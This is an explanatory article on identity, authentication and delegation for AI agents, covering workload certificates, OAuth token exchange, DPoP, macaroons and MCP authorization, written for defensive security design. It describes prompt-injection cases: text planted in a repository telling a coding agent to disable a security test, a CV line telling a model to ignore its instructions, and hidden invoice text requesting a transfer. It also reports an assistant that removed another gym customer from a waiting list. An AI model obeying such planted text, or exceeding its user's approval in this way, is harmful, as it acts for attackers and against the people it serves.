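# Identity and authentication for AI agents, and their order among other security controls

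## What identity means for an AI agent, and what it means for a control to come first

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or making payments, and carries them out through software tools. To do this inside a company, the agent has to log in to other systems, and those systems have to decide whether to let it in. Identity and authentication for AI agents is the part of computer security that covers how an agent can show which software it is and for whom it acts, and how much another system may conclude from this. The field grew out of identity and access management, the older discipline of issuing accounts to employees and keys to programs. The main guidance of 2026 agrees that agents should have their own identities. People in the field disagree about how much an identity accomplishes, and so about whether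 an organisation should build it before other protections.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the company's private code repository. The repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent might also run on the developer's own machine under the developer's account, a practice that *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as common. If the test were then switched off, the log would show one line with the developer's name on it. Nobody could tell from the log whether the developer did it, the agent did it on its own reading of the task, or the agent followed an instruction planted by a stranger. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic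 AI*, a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that services often record an agent's request in the same form as its user's. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that whoever took an action cannot later deny it.

### The basic terms

The language model is only one part of that coding agent. Much of the rest is the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. On the developer's laptop, the harness sends code to the model, receives a request to run the tests, and runs them. OpenAI warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself, and what the agent can access depends on the machine and the permissions around it. The harness can, however, hold secrets outside the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft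 written for the internet standards body IETF, forbids giving the model any access to an agent's credentials, because an attacker could persuade the model to disclose them.

A principal is any person, organisation or piece of software that a system can recognise and grant access to. The repository might recognise the developer as one principal and the nightly build server as another, but it has no entry for the agent, so it cannot record the agent by name in its log. A credential is what a principal presents as evidence that a name is its own, such as the access key that the developer keeps in a file on the laptop. The name alone is weak evidence because any program can send it.

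Authentication means checking that a principal is what it claims to be. For example, the repository tests the agent's key before it accepts the connection. Authorization means deciding whether a principal may take a particular action. The repository lets the agent propose a change but not merge it into the product. South calls authentication a prerequisite for authorization, because applying a rule about who may do something requires knowing who is acting. After an agent authenticates with a valid key, the repository still has to check whether each action the agent attempts is allowed.

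In delegation, one principal gives another limited authority to act on its behalf. For example, the developer could allow the agent to edit one repository until six o'clock. A record of proper delegation names both principals, and some protocols can put both names in one credential. The agent in the opening case was instead impersonating the developer, because it had full use of the developer's account and no identity of its own.

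Identity governance is the administrative work of registering identities, assigning owners, reviewing access and withdrawing it when it is no longer needed. For example, a company lists the coding agent under a named team and cancels the agent's access on the day the project closes. Architectural enforcement consists of controls outside the model that block an action whatever the agent decides. A network rule that allows downloads only from an approved list would stop the unapproved package, however persuasive the planted text. South illustrates the difference with a customer database. Under governance, an agent may be entitled to open the database, while a control at the point of use masks personal details before they reach the model.

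### Neither employee nor service account

Company login systems have long dealt with two main kinds of user, employees and service accounts. A service account belongs to a program, such as the one that makes the nightly backup. OpenAI shows why an agent fits neither kind by comparing how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoices. An employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and asks a manager about anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, and picks its own tools.

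Suppose the agent then notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so each component permits the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The employee would have escalated the decision, and the conventional program would have stopped.

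In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an ABC News report of a similar real case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes beyond the period the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent did what its user had asked, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not reverse the removal. The stakes were small, but the Directorate treats the incident as an example of unintended behaviour, which means that a genuine agent acting for a genuine user can still cause this kind of harm.

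An agent's freedom to choose its steps also makes it hard to set permissions in the usual way. Administrators aim for least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it. They can work out that access in advance for a backup program, because its code follows a known path. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

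Agents differ from employees in more basic ways too. An employee is one person, stays for months or years, and can answer for misconduct in court. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that an operator can copy a model and run many instances at once, that agents often keep no memory between sessions, and that they have no legal standing, so a person or organisation has to be responsible for them. Some agents also start sub-agents for parts of a task, and operators cannot always see this happen, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies. An agent that exists for ten minutes will be gone well before the next quarterly access review.

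All this makes "which agent is this?" an ambiguous question. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an identity can refer to, here applied to the bug fix:

| Kind of identity | What it names | In the bug-fix case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and architecture | The language model behind the coding agent | Until retraining |
| Agent | A configuration of instructions, persona and tools | The coding assistant as the company set it up | A session or task |
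| Workload | One running process | The copy running on the developer's laptop this morning | Until the process ends |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | Permission to work on this repository for this developer | As long as the grant |

One configuration may run as thousands of processes, so a log that names only the configuration can leave an investigator with thousands of candidates. A certificate for the process narrows the search to one, but it doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the instructions inside. OpenAI wants each access request to show who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, in a form that another system can verify. The invoice agent could have correctly identified itself and its employer, but it was acting for the wrong purpose. No entry in the table establishes that an action serves the purpose its principal had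 in mind.

Specialists disagree about how new the problem is. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload like any other, except that it consults a language model in a loop, and they try to meet its needs mostly by combining existing standards. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need an infrastructure designed from first principles. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Otsuka and colleagues rate the workload standards as ready for production use in authentication and find the worst gaps in delegation and governance.

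They also stress that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. That argument would count equally against passports, which don't predict their holders' conduct either. Employers accept this uncertainty partly because an employee has a contract and a reputation to lose. Even when an agent is identified, the penalties for its conduct fall on somebody else.

### Prompt injection

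Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, which engineers can fix by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no built-in boundary between the two because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so David C expects that engineers can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

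Models have since become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although attackers had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on instructions hidden in content that agents process. A failure rate of a few per cent is low for a single document but worrying for an agent that reads strangers' text all day and has access to a bank account.

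This weakness is central to the dispute over priorities because a hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials, so authentication succeeds and its requests come from the right machine under the right name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments, and goes unnoticed for a while because the logs show a trusted identity. The agencies blame both excessive access and weak identity controls, so both sides of the dispute can cite the example.

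### Three meanings of "first"

Saying that a control should come first may mean that other controls cannot work without it. Kasselman and colleagues arrange the parts of agent identity as a stack, with the identifier at the bottom, credentials above it, then authentication and authorization, and monitoring higher still. Each layer relies on guarantees from the layers below. "First" may also mean that the security team should build the control earliest, or that the control should get the largest share of money and of managers' attention.

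These orders can differ. Suppose the company with the parser bug decides that agents may propose changes but only people may merge them. The repository cannot apply that rule until it can tell agents from people, so identity comes first logically. Issuing separate identities might take months, while an engineer could spend an afternoon putting the coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with a network route only to the repository. The sandbox would restrict whichever agent was inside it, with or without its own identity, so it could come first in time. The largest expense might be something else, such as rebuilding an old deployment system that cannot check individual requests. Before doing any of this, the company would have to know that an agent was running on that laptop.

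Published advice tends to mix claims about dependence with claims about priority. NIST makes the first kind when it describes established identity practice as the foundation for future agent protocols, and the second when it calls a review of that practice perhaps one of the most important steps an organisation can take. The claim about priority needs its own argument, because a foundation may already be sound or easy to repair. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model, but compares those safeguards with attempts to keep hostile text away from the model, and does not include identity in the comparison.

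There are three views on the right order. The identity-first view, which NIST's post represents, is that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it, because other protections depend on these. The enforcement-first view is that sandboxes, network limits, payment caps and similar barriers should come before refinements to identity, because an attacker can mislead a model whose credentials are all in order. The third view is that an organisation should list its agents, rank them by blast radius (the harm an agent could still do after all enforced controls are applied) and build several overlapping controls together. OpenAI's checklist and the six agencies' guidance come closest to this third view.

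## How an agent proves what it is

The coding agent in the bug-fix case logs in to the repository with a static API key, a long random string that the service issued months ago and the developer keeps in a file. The harness sends the string with every request. The repository looks it up, finds the developer's account and serves the request. This check establishes that the sender has the string, but not which program sent it, from what machine, or how the sender got it. A stranger who copies the string can use it from another computer.

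A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who holds it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys have no cryptographic tie to their holder, carry no identity, tend to be long-lived, and are hard for administrators to replace. People keep using them partly for organisational reasons. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer, perhaps one per chat channel or code repository. The person who creates such an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use, so all the customer's agents share a single credential and the service cannot tell them apart.

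The alternatives rely on key pairs. A program generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). It signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, so the program can prove that it holds the private key without sending it. Somebody still has to vouch that the public key belongs to the coding agent and not to an impostor. Workload identity systems automate this step.

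### How a running program gets a certificate

A workload identity is an identity issued to running software, based on evidence of where and how it runs. The best-established specification is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. Both are projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source body. The foundation gave SPIRE "graduated" status, its highest maturity level, in August 2022, according to KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*. Neither project was originally designed for AI agents, and companies use them for ordinary programs such as web servers and databases.

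A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example spiffe://acme.com/engineering/coding-agent. The first part, acme.com, is the trust domain, which here is the company. One authority signs all identities within that domain. Before the agent can have this name, an administrator adds a registration entry to the SPIRE server. The entry pairs the name with selectors, which are the properties a process must have to receive the name.

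SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes this process on a rented Amazon server. Each machine runs a small helper program called the SPIRE Agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. To attest the machine, the helper gets the machine's identity document from Amazon when it starts and sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks with Amazon that the document is valid. On hardware the company owns, the evidence might instead be a private key in a Trusted Platform Module (a chip made for storing keys) or a single-use code that an administrator enters at installation. Once the machine is attested, the server gives the helper its own certificate and sends it only the registration entries that apply to that machine.

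Next, the helper verifies the process. The coding agent requests an identity from the helper over a local channel, without presenting a password or key. The helper uses the operating system's kernel to identify the process making the request, then collects facts about it, such as its user account and file path. According to Evertrust, a security vendor, the helper can also check other properties, including a hash of the program file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If the facts match a registration entry, the helper gives the agent the corresponding credential. The company doesn't have to put a secret in the agent's configuration, so there is none for a developer to commit to the repository by accident.

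The credential can be an X.509 certificate, the format websites use, or a signed token. A certificate contains the name and a public key, signed by the authority, and can't prove identity without the matching private key. The signed token is also a bearer token. SPIFFE warns that an attacker who intercepts one can replay it, and recommends certificates whenever possible. Both expire quickly. By default, SPIRE's certificates last one hour and its tokens last five minutes, according to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*.

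### Mutual TLS and renewal

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and each side checks the other's certificate against the public root certificates of the trust domain. Each side also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which somebody who has only copied the certificate can't do. This gives the repository good evidence that it is connected to spiffe://acme.com/engineering/coding-agent, and gives the agent good evidence that it is sending company code to the real repository.

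Many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their services. It ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one, so the repository receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Here Kasselman and colleagues turn to two tokens under development in WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. The first binds the agent's name to a public key. The second is a proof that the agent signs for each request, containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the first token. Both tokens pass through proxies intact, but neither is tied to the encrypted connection, so a recipient could accept a message relayed by an attacker if it doesn't check that the proof was meant for it and that the number hasn't been used before.

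The WIMSE texts are drafts. According to the IETF notes of the group's July 2026 meeting, the credentials draft was in its last round of working-group comments, and the proof-token authors hoped to finish before the next meeting in San Francisco.

Before a certificate expires, the helper obtains a replacement with new keys. Kasselman and colleagues want the software and its environment reassessed at each renewal, so that an agent that no longer qualifies loses access when its old credential expires. Administrators then don't have to cancel credentials one at a time. In June, Yaron Sheffer objected that the draft did not cover removing an agent's identity at the end of its life or checks between renewals (review reproduced in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). The July version still describes only issue and renewal, although it lets systems circulate a warning when an agent's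 risk level changes. If someone tampers with a process one minute after it receives a one-hour certificate, and no system sends a warning, the process keeps a valid identity for another 59 minutes.

### What attestation takes for granted

If the selectors are out of date or too loose, the system can issue an identity to the wrong program, as NHIMG's *spiffe attestation* cautions. The developer's laptop is a bad case because the coding agent runs there under the developer's own user account. An entry that required only that account would give the agent's identity to any script the developer started, including malware. The administrator could add a hash of the program file, but would then need a new entry whenever the harness is updated. Laptops also lack a cloud provider to vouch for them. The notes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) record a suggestion from a June meeting that a company's device-management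 software could supply evidence about such machines.

SPIFFE also assumes that workloads are isolated well enough that a malicious one cannot steal another's credentials, and it leaves the means of isolation to the operator. So a sandbox around the agent, which looked like an alternative to identity in the bug-fix case, is also needed to trust the agent's identity. Kasselman and colleagues' stack, which puts the identifier at the bottom, does not show this dependence.

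The scheme also assumes that the company runs the agent itself. Sheffer thinks it suits software built in-house well but suits purchased or rented agents much less, since the customer may be unable to inspect them or install credentials in them. Carleton's proposal is meant for hosted agents of this kind. The platform signs a statement giving the agent's identifier and properties, and the customer's administrator configures each service once to trust the platform's signature, so new agents need no further setup there. The customer has to trust the platform about what is running, because the proposal leaves runtime attestation out of scope. The signed statement is also still a bearer credential. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the text as an early, exploratory draft that does not represent the company's position. Most of the draft's sections are placeholders.

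### Following a stolen token

Once an agent has proved its identity, it often receives a second credential, an access token under OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to a service. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a matching private key, and DPoP is one way to make such tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines the method. The IETF has approved it as a Proposed Standard, so it is more settled than the WIMSE drafts.

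The agent generates a key pair and signs a proof when it requests an access token. The authorization server, which issues tokens, writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. The agent then sends a newly signed proof with every request. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the proof covers the type of request, the address and a hash of the access token. The receiving service checks the signature, compares these details with the actual request, and checks that the public key that verifies the proof matches the fingerprint in the token.

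Suppose a thief finds the agent's access token in a debugging log.

- The thief sends the token by itself. The service rejects it because the proof is missing.
- The thief generates a new key pair and signs a proof with it. The signature is valid, but the thief's key does not match the fingerprint in the token.
- The thief puts the agent's public key into the proof. Now the fingerprint matches, but without the private key the thief cannot produce a valid signature.
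- The log also contains one of the agent's old proofs, and the thief reuses it. That proof fits only one type of request to one address, and even for an identical request, the service can recognise its unique number and its age.

The defence fails if the thief also gets the private key. A hardware chip can make the key very hard to copy, but an attacker who controls the machine may not need a copy, because software on the machine can have the chip sign anything. Prompt injection requires no theft, because the agent itself signs the harmful request, which then passes every check.

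That last problem limits what a company gains by keeping credentials away from the language model. Sheffer had asked for the draft's rule on this in June. Bu replied that the component holding the keys should also accept only narrowly defined requests from the model's side and be able to refuse them. Only the ability to refuse stops a hijacked model from having the key used on its behalf, and it puts enforcement inside the login system.

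### How much a short lifetime helps

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If a company replaces its API keys every 90 days and a key leaks on the day it is issued, the thief can use it for up to 90 days, or 129,600 minutes. A stolen five-minute token works for at most 5 minutes, so the API key could be usable for 25,920 times as long.

The arithmetic behind this number is correct, but it is a poor measure of safety because it compares the longest possible periods of use, not how much harm someone could do in them. A script can copy a small repository in well under five minutes. The short lifetime helps most against people who try to use a credential long after it was issued, such as someone who finds one in last month's backup.

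The ratio also holds only if the thief steals once and leaves. An attacker who still controls the machine can obtain a new token every five minutes and keep access for as long as that control lasts. The ratio then falls to about 1, because the same attacker could also read each new API key. The calculation also leaves out permissions, yet most companies would rather lose a 90-day key that gives access only to public documentation than a five-minute token that can delete the production database.

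Credential lifetimes can also add up. The sample statement in Carleton's draft is valid for five minutes, but an agent exchanges it for an access token with its own lifetime. If the token lasted an hour, a thief who stole the statement and exchanged it at the last moment would have 65 minutes. The ratio would then drop from 25,920 to about 1,994, which is still a large improvement on a 90-day key. Such ratios should count the whole chain of credentials, not only the one with the shortest lifetime.

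### What the name refers to

A certificate proves that a process is entitled to a name, but people reading the logs also need to know what the name refers to. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent. This identifier names the workload. The language model is a separate party, and the agent authenticates to it as it does to the repository. A company could therefore replace the model behind its coding agent and keep the same identifier, although the agent's behaviour might change a good deal.

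The identifier may not identify a single running copy either. A SPIFFE workload may consist of many instances that perform the same task, and copies on one machine that match the same registration entry can receive the same certificate from the helper. Otsuka and colleagues expect workload identity to distinguish such copies, but it can do so only if the operator writes registration entries specific enough to separate them.

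OpenAI treats an agent's identity as made up of several parts. A bill of materials documents the software behind the agent, with evidence of its origin and integrity. A runtime identity identifies the workload doing the job. A task identifier records what someone asked for, and client and session identifiers record the program and the session through which the agent works. OpenAI says that "a runtime credential is not task authority" and describes a task token tied to both the runtime and the person who started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials for particular services.

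| What a name could refer to | Possible evidence | Place in the IETF draft | Place in OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Hash of the weights, or the provider's word | A separate party | Bill of materials, if it includes the model |
| Prompt and settings | Hash of the configuration | Can influence whether the agent gets a credential | Bill of materials, if it includes them |
| Harness | Hash of the program file | Part of the workload | Client identifier |
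| Running instance | Certificate and private key | Depends on how finely the operator assigns names | Runtime identity |
| Session | Session token | No identifier of its own | Session identifier |
| Task | Task or transaction token | The agent's "mission", outside its identifier | Task identifier |

An access rule needs a stable name, because otherwise the repository's permissions would have to be rewritten for every ten-minute process. But an investigator needs to know which copy acted, in which session and on what task. Kasselman and colleagues partly meet this need by requiring the audit log to record the agent, the user if there is one, the requested action, the decision and a number linking related events. OpenAI's list is more complete, but it is advice in a vendor's guide, and no single standard covers all the facets.

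Carleton instead attaches the identifier to the configured agent, because a hosted agent may last for weeks or months while its processes start and stop. The identifier is an opaque code that stays the same when the agent is renamed and that the platform never reassigns. The "Support Triage Agent" in Carleton's example could get a new title without losing its permissions or history.

Some WIMSE participants doubt that an agent is always a workload. In July one opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions, and another wondered whether an agent that has only a client name and a shared secret counts as a workload. Karthik Rampalli described a related problem in which sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the parent. Others replied that binding credentials to keys should prevent this sharing. That seems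 right for sub-agents on separate machines, but it is hard to see how a key could distinguish sub-agents inside one process, since they all have access to the key.

Work on the draft continued despite these disputes. The third revision by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026, was the last before the working group took over the text. Its successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, is still a draft and could change or lapse. In April, Otsuka and colleagues marked down an earlier version because its security sections were unfinished. The July version fills in those sections mainly by referring to the security advice in the standards it combines.

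Companies can already use parts of the approach. At the June meeting, participants shared documentation on workload identity federation from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data-storage company Snowflake. Under workload identity federation, a service accepts an identity issued by the customer's own systems instead of an API key. The three companies' versions differ, according to the July notes.

### Why attested code can still misbehave

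Attestation gives fairly strong assurance about a backup program. If its hash matches the version that engineers reviewed, they know which files it will copy and where it will send them. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the evidence as covering the machine and how the workload got onto it. For a backup program, that evidence answers most questions about its behavior.

The coding agent's next action depends on its code, the model's weights, its standing instructions, everything it has read so far and often a random draw. Attestation can cover the first three at best. After that check, the agent reads the text planted in the repository and tries to switch off the security test. The hash of its program hasn't changed, so the agent would still pass if the harness renewed its certificate at that moment.

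A company usually cannot verify even the model's weights. The harness may run on the company's attested machine while the model runs at a provider. Mutual TLS would show that the agent is connected to the provider's server, but not which version of the model is answering. Providers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues note that these give no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one on the card.

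The behavior of ordinary programs also depends on their input, and a fully attested web server can still be open to SQL injection. But an engineer can find that flaw by reading the code and fix it, and the new hash then identifies a safer program. Nobody can read a model's weights and list the inputs that would make it misbehave. Even if the model rarely fails in tests, a hash doesn't guarantee that it won't fail in use.

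Otsuka and colleagues respond by defining identity more broadly, as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do, together with the degree of confidence that the two match. This definition covers what a manager wants to know, but it is less useful at login, when the repository must accept or refuse a connection at once and has no record of what the agent is about to do. Past conduct can still affect later access. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent's operational state to influence whether it gets its next credential, so a company could refuse renewal to a coding agent that had just tried to disable a test. But the refusal would come after the attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded would depend on what the repository allowed.

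## How an agent proves on whose behalf it acts

A certificate can show that a request came from the invoice agent, but a payments service must also verify who asked the agent to pay before it releases money. The easiest arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent uses an accounts clerk's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, IETF standard, January 2020) supports both impersonation and delegation, in which the credential names both the clerk and the agent.

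An authorization server can limit the risk of impersonation by issuing a token in the clerk's name that works once, for one minute, at one service. The receiving service needs no changes, because the token looks like an ordinary user's. But an administrator who suspects the agent has to block the clerk as well, and the service cannot apply a rule such as "agents may not change a supplier's bank details".

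### One payment through OAuth

Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code flow when a person delegates to an agent. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent opens the authorization server's login page in the clerk's browser. The clerk signs in there, preferably with a passkey, so the agent never handles the clerk's password. The page lists the access that the agent wants, and the clerk approves it.
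2. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The agent had earlier made up a random secret and given the server only its hash. It must now produce the secret along with the code, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
3. The agent redeems the code and authenticates itself to the server, for example with its workload certificate. It receives an access token containing claims, which are labelled statements signed by the server. The "client_id" claim names the agent and the "sub" claim (for "subject") names the clerk.
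4. The agent asks the server to exchange this token for one that works only at the payments service. It sends a subject token, which stands for the clerk, an actor token, which identifies the agent, and the address of the payments service.

Reduced to its main claims, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "accounts-clerk",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud":   "payments-service",
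  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create"
}
```

The "act" claim identifies the actor, and the "aud" (audience) claim identifies the only service that should accept the token. Before paying, the payments service verifies the server's signature, checks that the token is intended for this service, and applies its rules to the clerk and the agent together.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the agent leaves out the actor token, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token. Even if the agent includes it, the server decides whether to put both names in the new token. Jones and colleagues also warn against letting unidentified programs exchange tokens, because anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for tokens that work at other services.

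Requesting access to several services at once is also risky, because the standard applies every requested scope (a named permission) to every requested service. An agent that needs to read the invoice archive and create payments might request both services with the scopes "read" and "create". That request covers four permissions, including one to create records in the archive. Two separate exchanges would give the agent only the two permissions it needs.

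Developers do not yet agree on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", while South accepts either "act" or another claim, "azp". McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that such differences force companies to rely on private conventions. That draft would use "client_id" for the registered application, "sub" for whoever gave the authority, and the name inside "act" for whoever is using that authority. Distinguishing the application from the agent matters once one application runs many agents.

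### A chain of three

The clerk may read invoices, write to the accounts and make payments of up to $500. Company policy lets the invoice agent read and pay up to $200. The agent starts a sub-agent to extract figures from PDF invoices, and the sub-agent may only read. At each step, the new holder should get only the permissions that the previous holder had and that its own limits also allow. For amounts, the smaller limit applies.

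| Holder | Own limits | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read, write, pay up to $500 | Read, write, pay up to $500 |
| Invoice agent | Read, pay up to $200 | Read, pay up to min($500, $200) = $200 |
| Sub-agent | Read | Read |

The agent loses "write" because its own limits exclude it, and the sub-agent loses "pay" because its limits exclude that. If the clerk could pay only $100, the agent's limit would be min($100, $200) = $100, because the clerk cannot delegate more authority than the clerk has.

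If the agent skips a token exchange and gives the sub-agent its own token, the sub-agent can pay up to $200. If one of the PDFs contains hidden text asking for a transfer of $190, and the sub-agent follows it, the payments service receives a valid token and a request within its limit. The log records the invoice agent as the requester, although the sub-agent made the request. If the clerk's original token had been passed down the whole chain, the sub-agent could have written to the accounts and paid $500, and the log would have recorded only the clerk.

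South calls the narrowing at each step scope attenuation. Token exchange allows it but does not enforce it, because the standard leaves policy to whoever runs the server. Token exchange can also record the chain by nesting one "act" claim inside another. The outermost claim names the current actor (the sub-agent), and the inner one names the invoice agent. Services may base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, so the inner names are informational.

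The nested names in this history are only the authorization server's record of what happened, because that server signs the whole token and the agents in the chain sign nothing. South wants the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify every step back to the user cryptographically. Within one company, trusting the company's own server is probably good enough.

Spending limits cause a further problem that intersection does not solve. If the limit is $200 per payment, the agent can make ten payments and spend $2,000. If the limit is $200 in total, a token cannot keep track of the total by itself, so an agent that gives two payment sub-agents a $200 token each lets them spend $400 between them unless the payments service keeps one running total for both.

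### What the extensions add

An ordinary scope is a single word, such as "payments.create", and cannot express "up to $200, to this supplier". Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard from 2023, let an agent send a structured description instead, with fields for the type of access, the permitted actions and details such as amount and payee. The authorization server can show these details to the clerk for approval and put them in the token. The payments service still has to interpret the fields and enforce them.

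Transaction tokens protect a request after the payments service accepts it. Such a service often consists of many small programs, and passing the agent's access token among them leaves copies in logs and crash reports. An attacker who finds a copy could use it to start a new, larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want the service to swap the access token for a transaction token, which fixes the details of one transaction, including its amount, and doesn't work as an access token. A stolen transaction token for a $150 payment would not authorise one of $1,500. The specification is still a draft.

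The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) reduces the number of logins. A company's employees typically sign in through one identity provider, which the company's outside services trust. The agent's application sends the identity provider evidence that the employee has logged in, and receives a signed grant addressed to one service's authorization server. That server exchanges the grant for an access token. According to Anthropic, whose Claude products support the method, the server first verifies the grant's issuer and signature, then checks its type, audience, client, expiry time and unique identifier. The employee sees no consent page for that service because an administrator has already approved the access.

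Token exchange and ID-JAG require a call to a server each time. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key K and computes a keyed hash of the token's identifier:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

To add a restriction such as "read only", the agent computes

s₁ = H(s₀, "read only")

and gives the sub-agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The service knows K, so it can recompute both values and check that they match. The sub-agent can add another restriction, such as "only invoice 4471", by hashing again from s₁. It cannot remove "read only", because it would need s₀, and nobody can work backwards through the hash. Biscuit tokens achieve much the same with public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without holding a secret that would also let it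 create new ones.

Neither format requires an agent to narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, so a careless agent can still hand over its full macaroon, just as it can its full access token. Binding the token to the agent's private key, as DPoP does, defends better against this mistake because the sub-agent then has to get its own token. According to South, exchanging tokens through a central server makes policy and revocation easier but slows each request, while tokens narrowed offline suit fast-changing networks of agents but are hard to revoke.

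### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. A host application, such as a chat program or code editor, contains an MCP client, which talks to an MCP server in front of each tool. South notes that MCP originally had no authentication.

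Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out an OAuth flow for servers reached over the web. Authorization is still optional in the current version, dated 28 July 2026. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should not use this flow. They get their credentials from their environment instead. The rules below therefore do not protect a coding agent's local tools.

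To connect to a remote MCP server, the client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and replies with the location of a document listing its authorization servers, and ideally with the scopes the request needs. The client then identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where it publishes a description of itself. It opens the user's browser for approval, and both its authorization request and its token request must name the MCP server it is trying to reach.

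A client that uses dozens of authorization servers may connect to a malicious one, which could trick it into handing over a code from a legitimate server. The July version therefore requires the client to record which server it expects and to compare that name, character by character, with any name in the reply. The Agentic AI Foundation expects such checks to make it less likely that a client or server accepts a credential from the wrong source. For now, authorization servers are encouraged but not required to include their name. If a reply contains no name and the server has not announced that it includes one, the client proceeds without the check.

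MCP also prohibits the token forwarding that broke the chain of three. A server must reject, and must not forward, any token not issued for it. According to the security pages of the Model Context Protocol (2026), tying tokens to an audience works only if the authorization server supports it. The prohibition also doesn't specify how an MCP server should log in to the system behind it, such as a customer database, and in October 2025 South found that developers often wrote their own solutions. Kasselman and colleagues recommend token exchange, which is not among the standards MCP lists as its basis. Rich Authorization Requests are not listed either, so a $200 limit would have to be set in the payment tool's own rules.

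Permissions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tend to grow during a task. If an agent has permission to read files and tries to change one, the server refuses and names the missing permission, or scope. The client should then request a new token with both the old and new scopes, so that it doesn't lose access it may need later. This saves the user from repeated approvals, but an agent that needed to change one file may still be able to change files hours later. Clients are supposed to request only the scopes they need, but MCP's rules for adding scopes don't include a step for giving one up.

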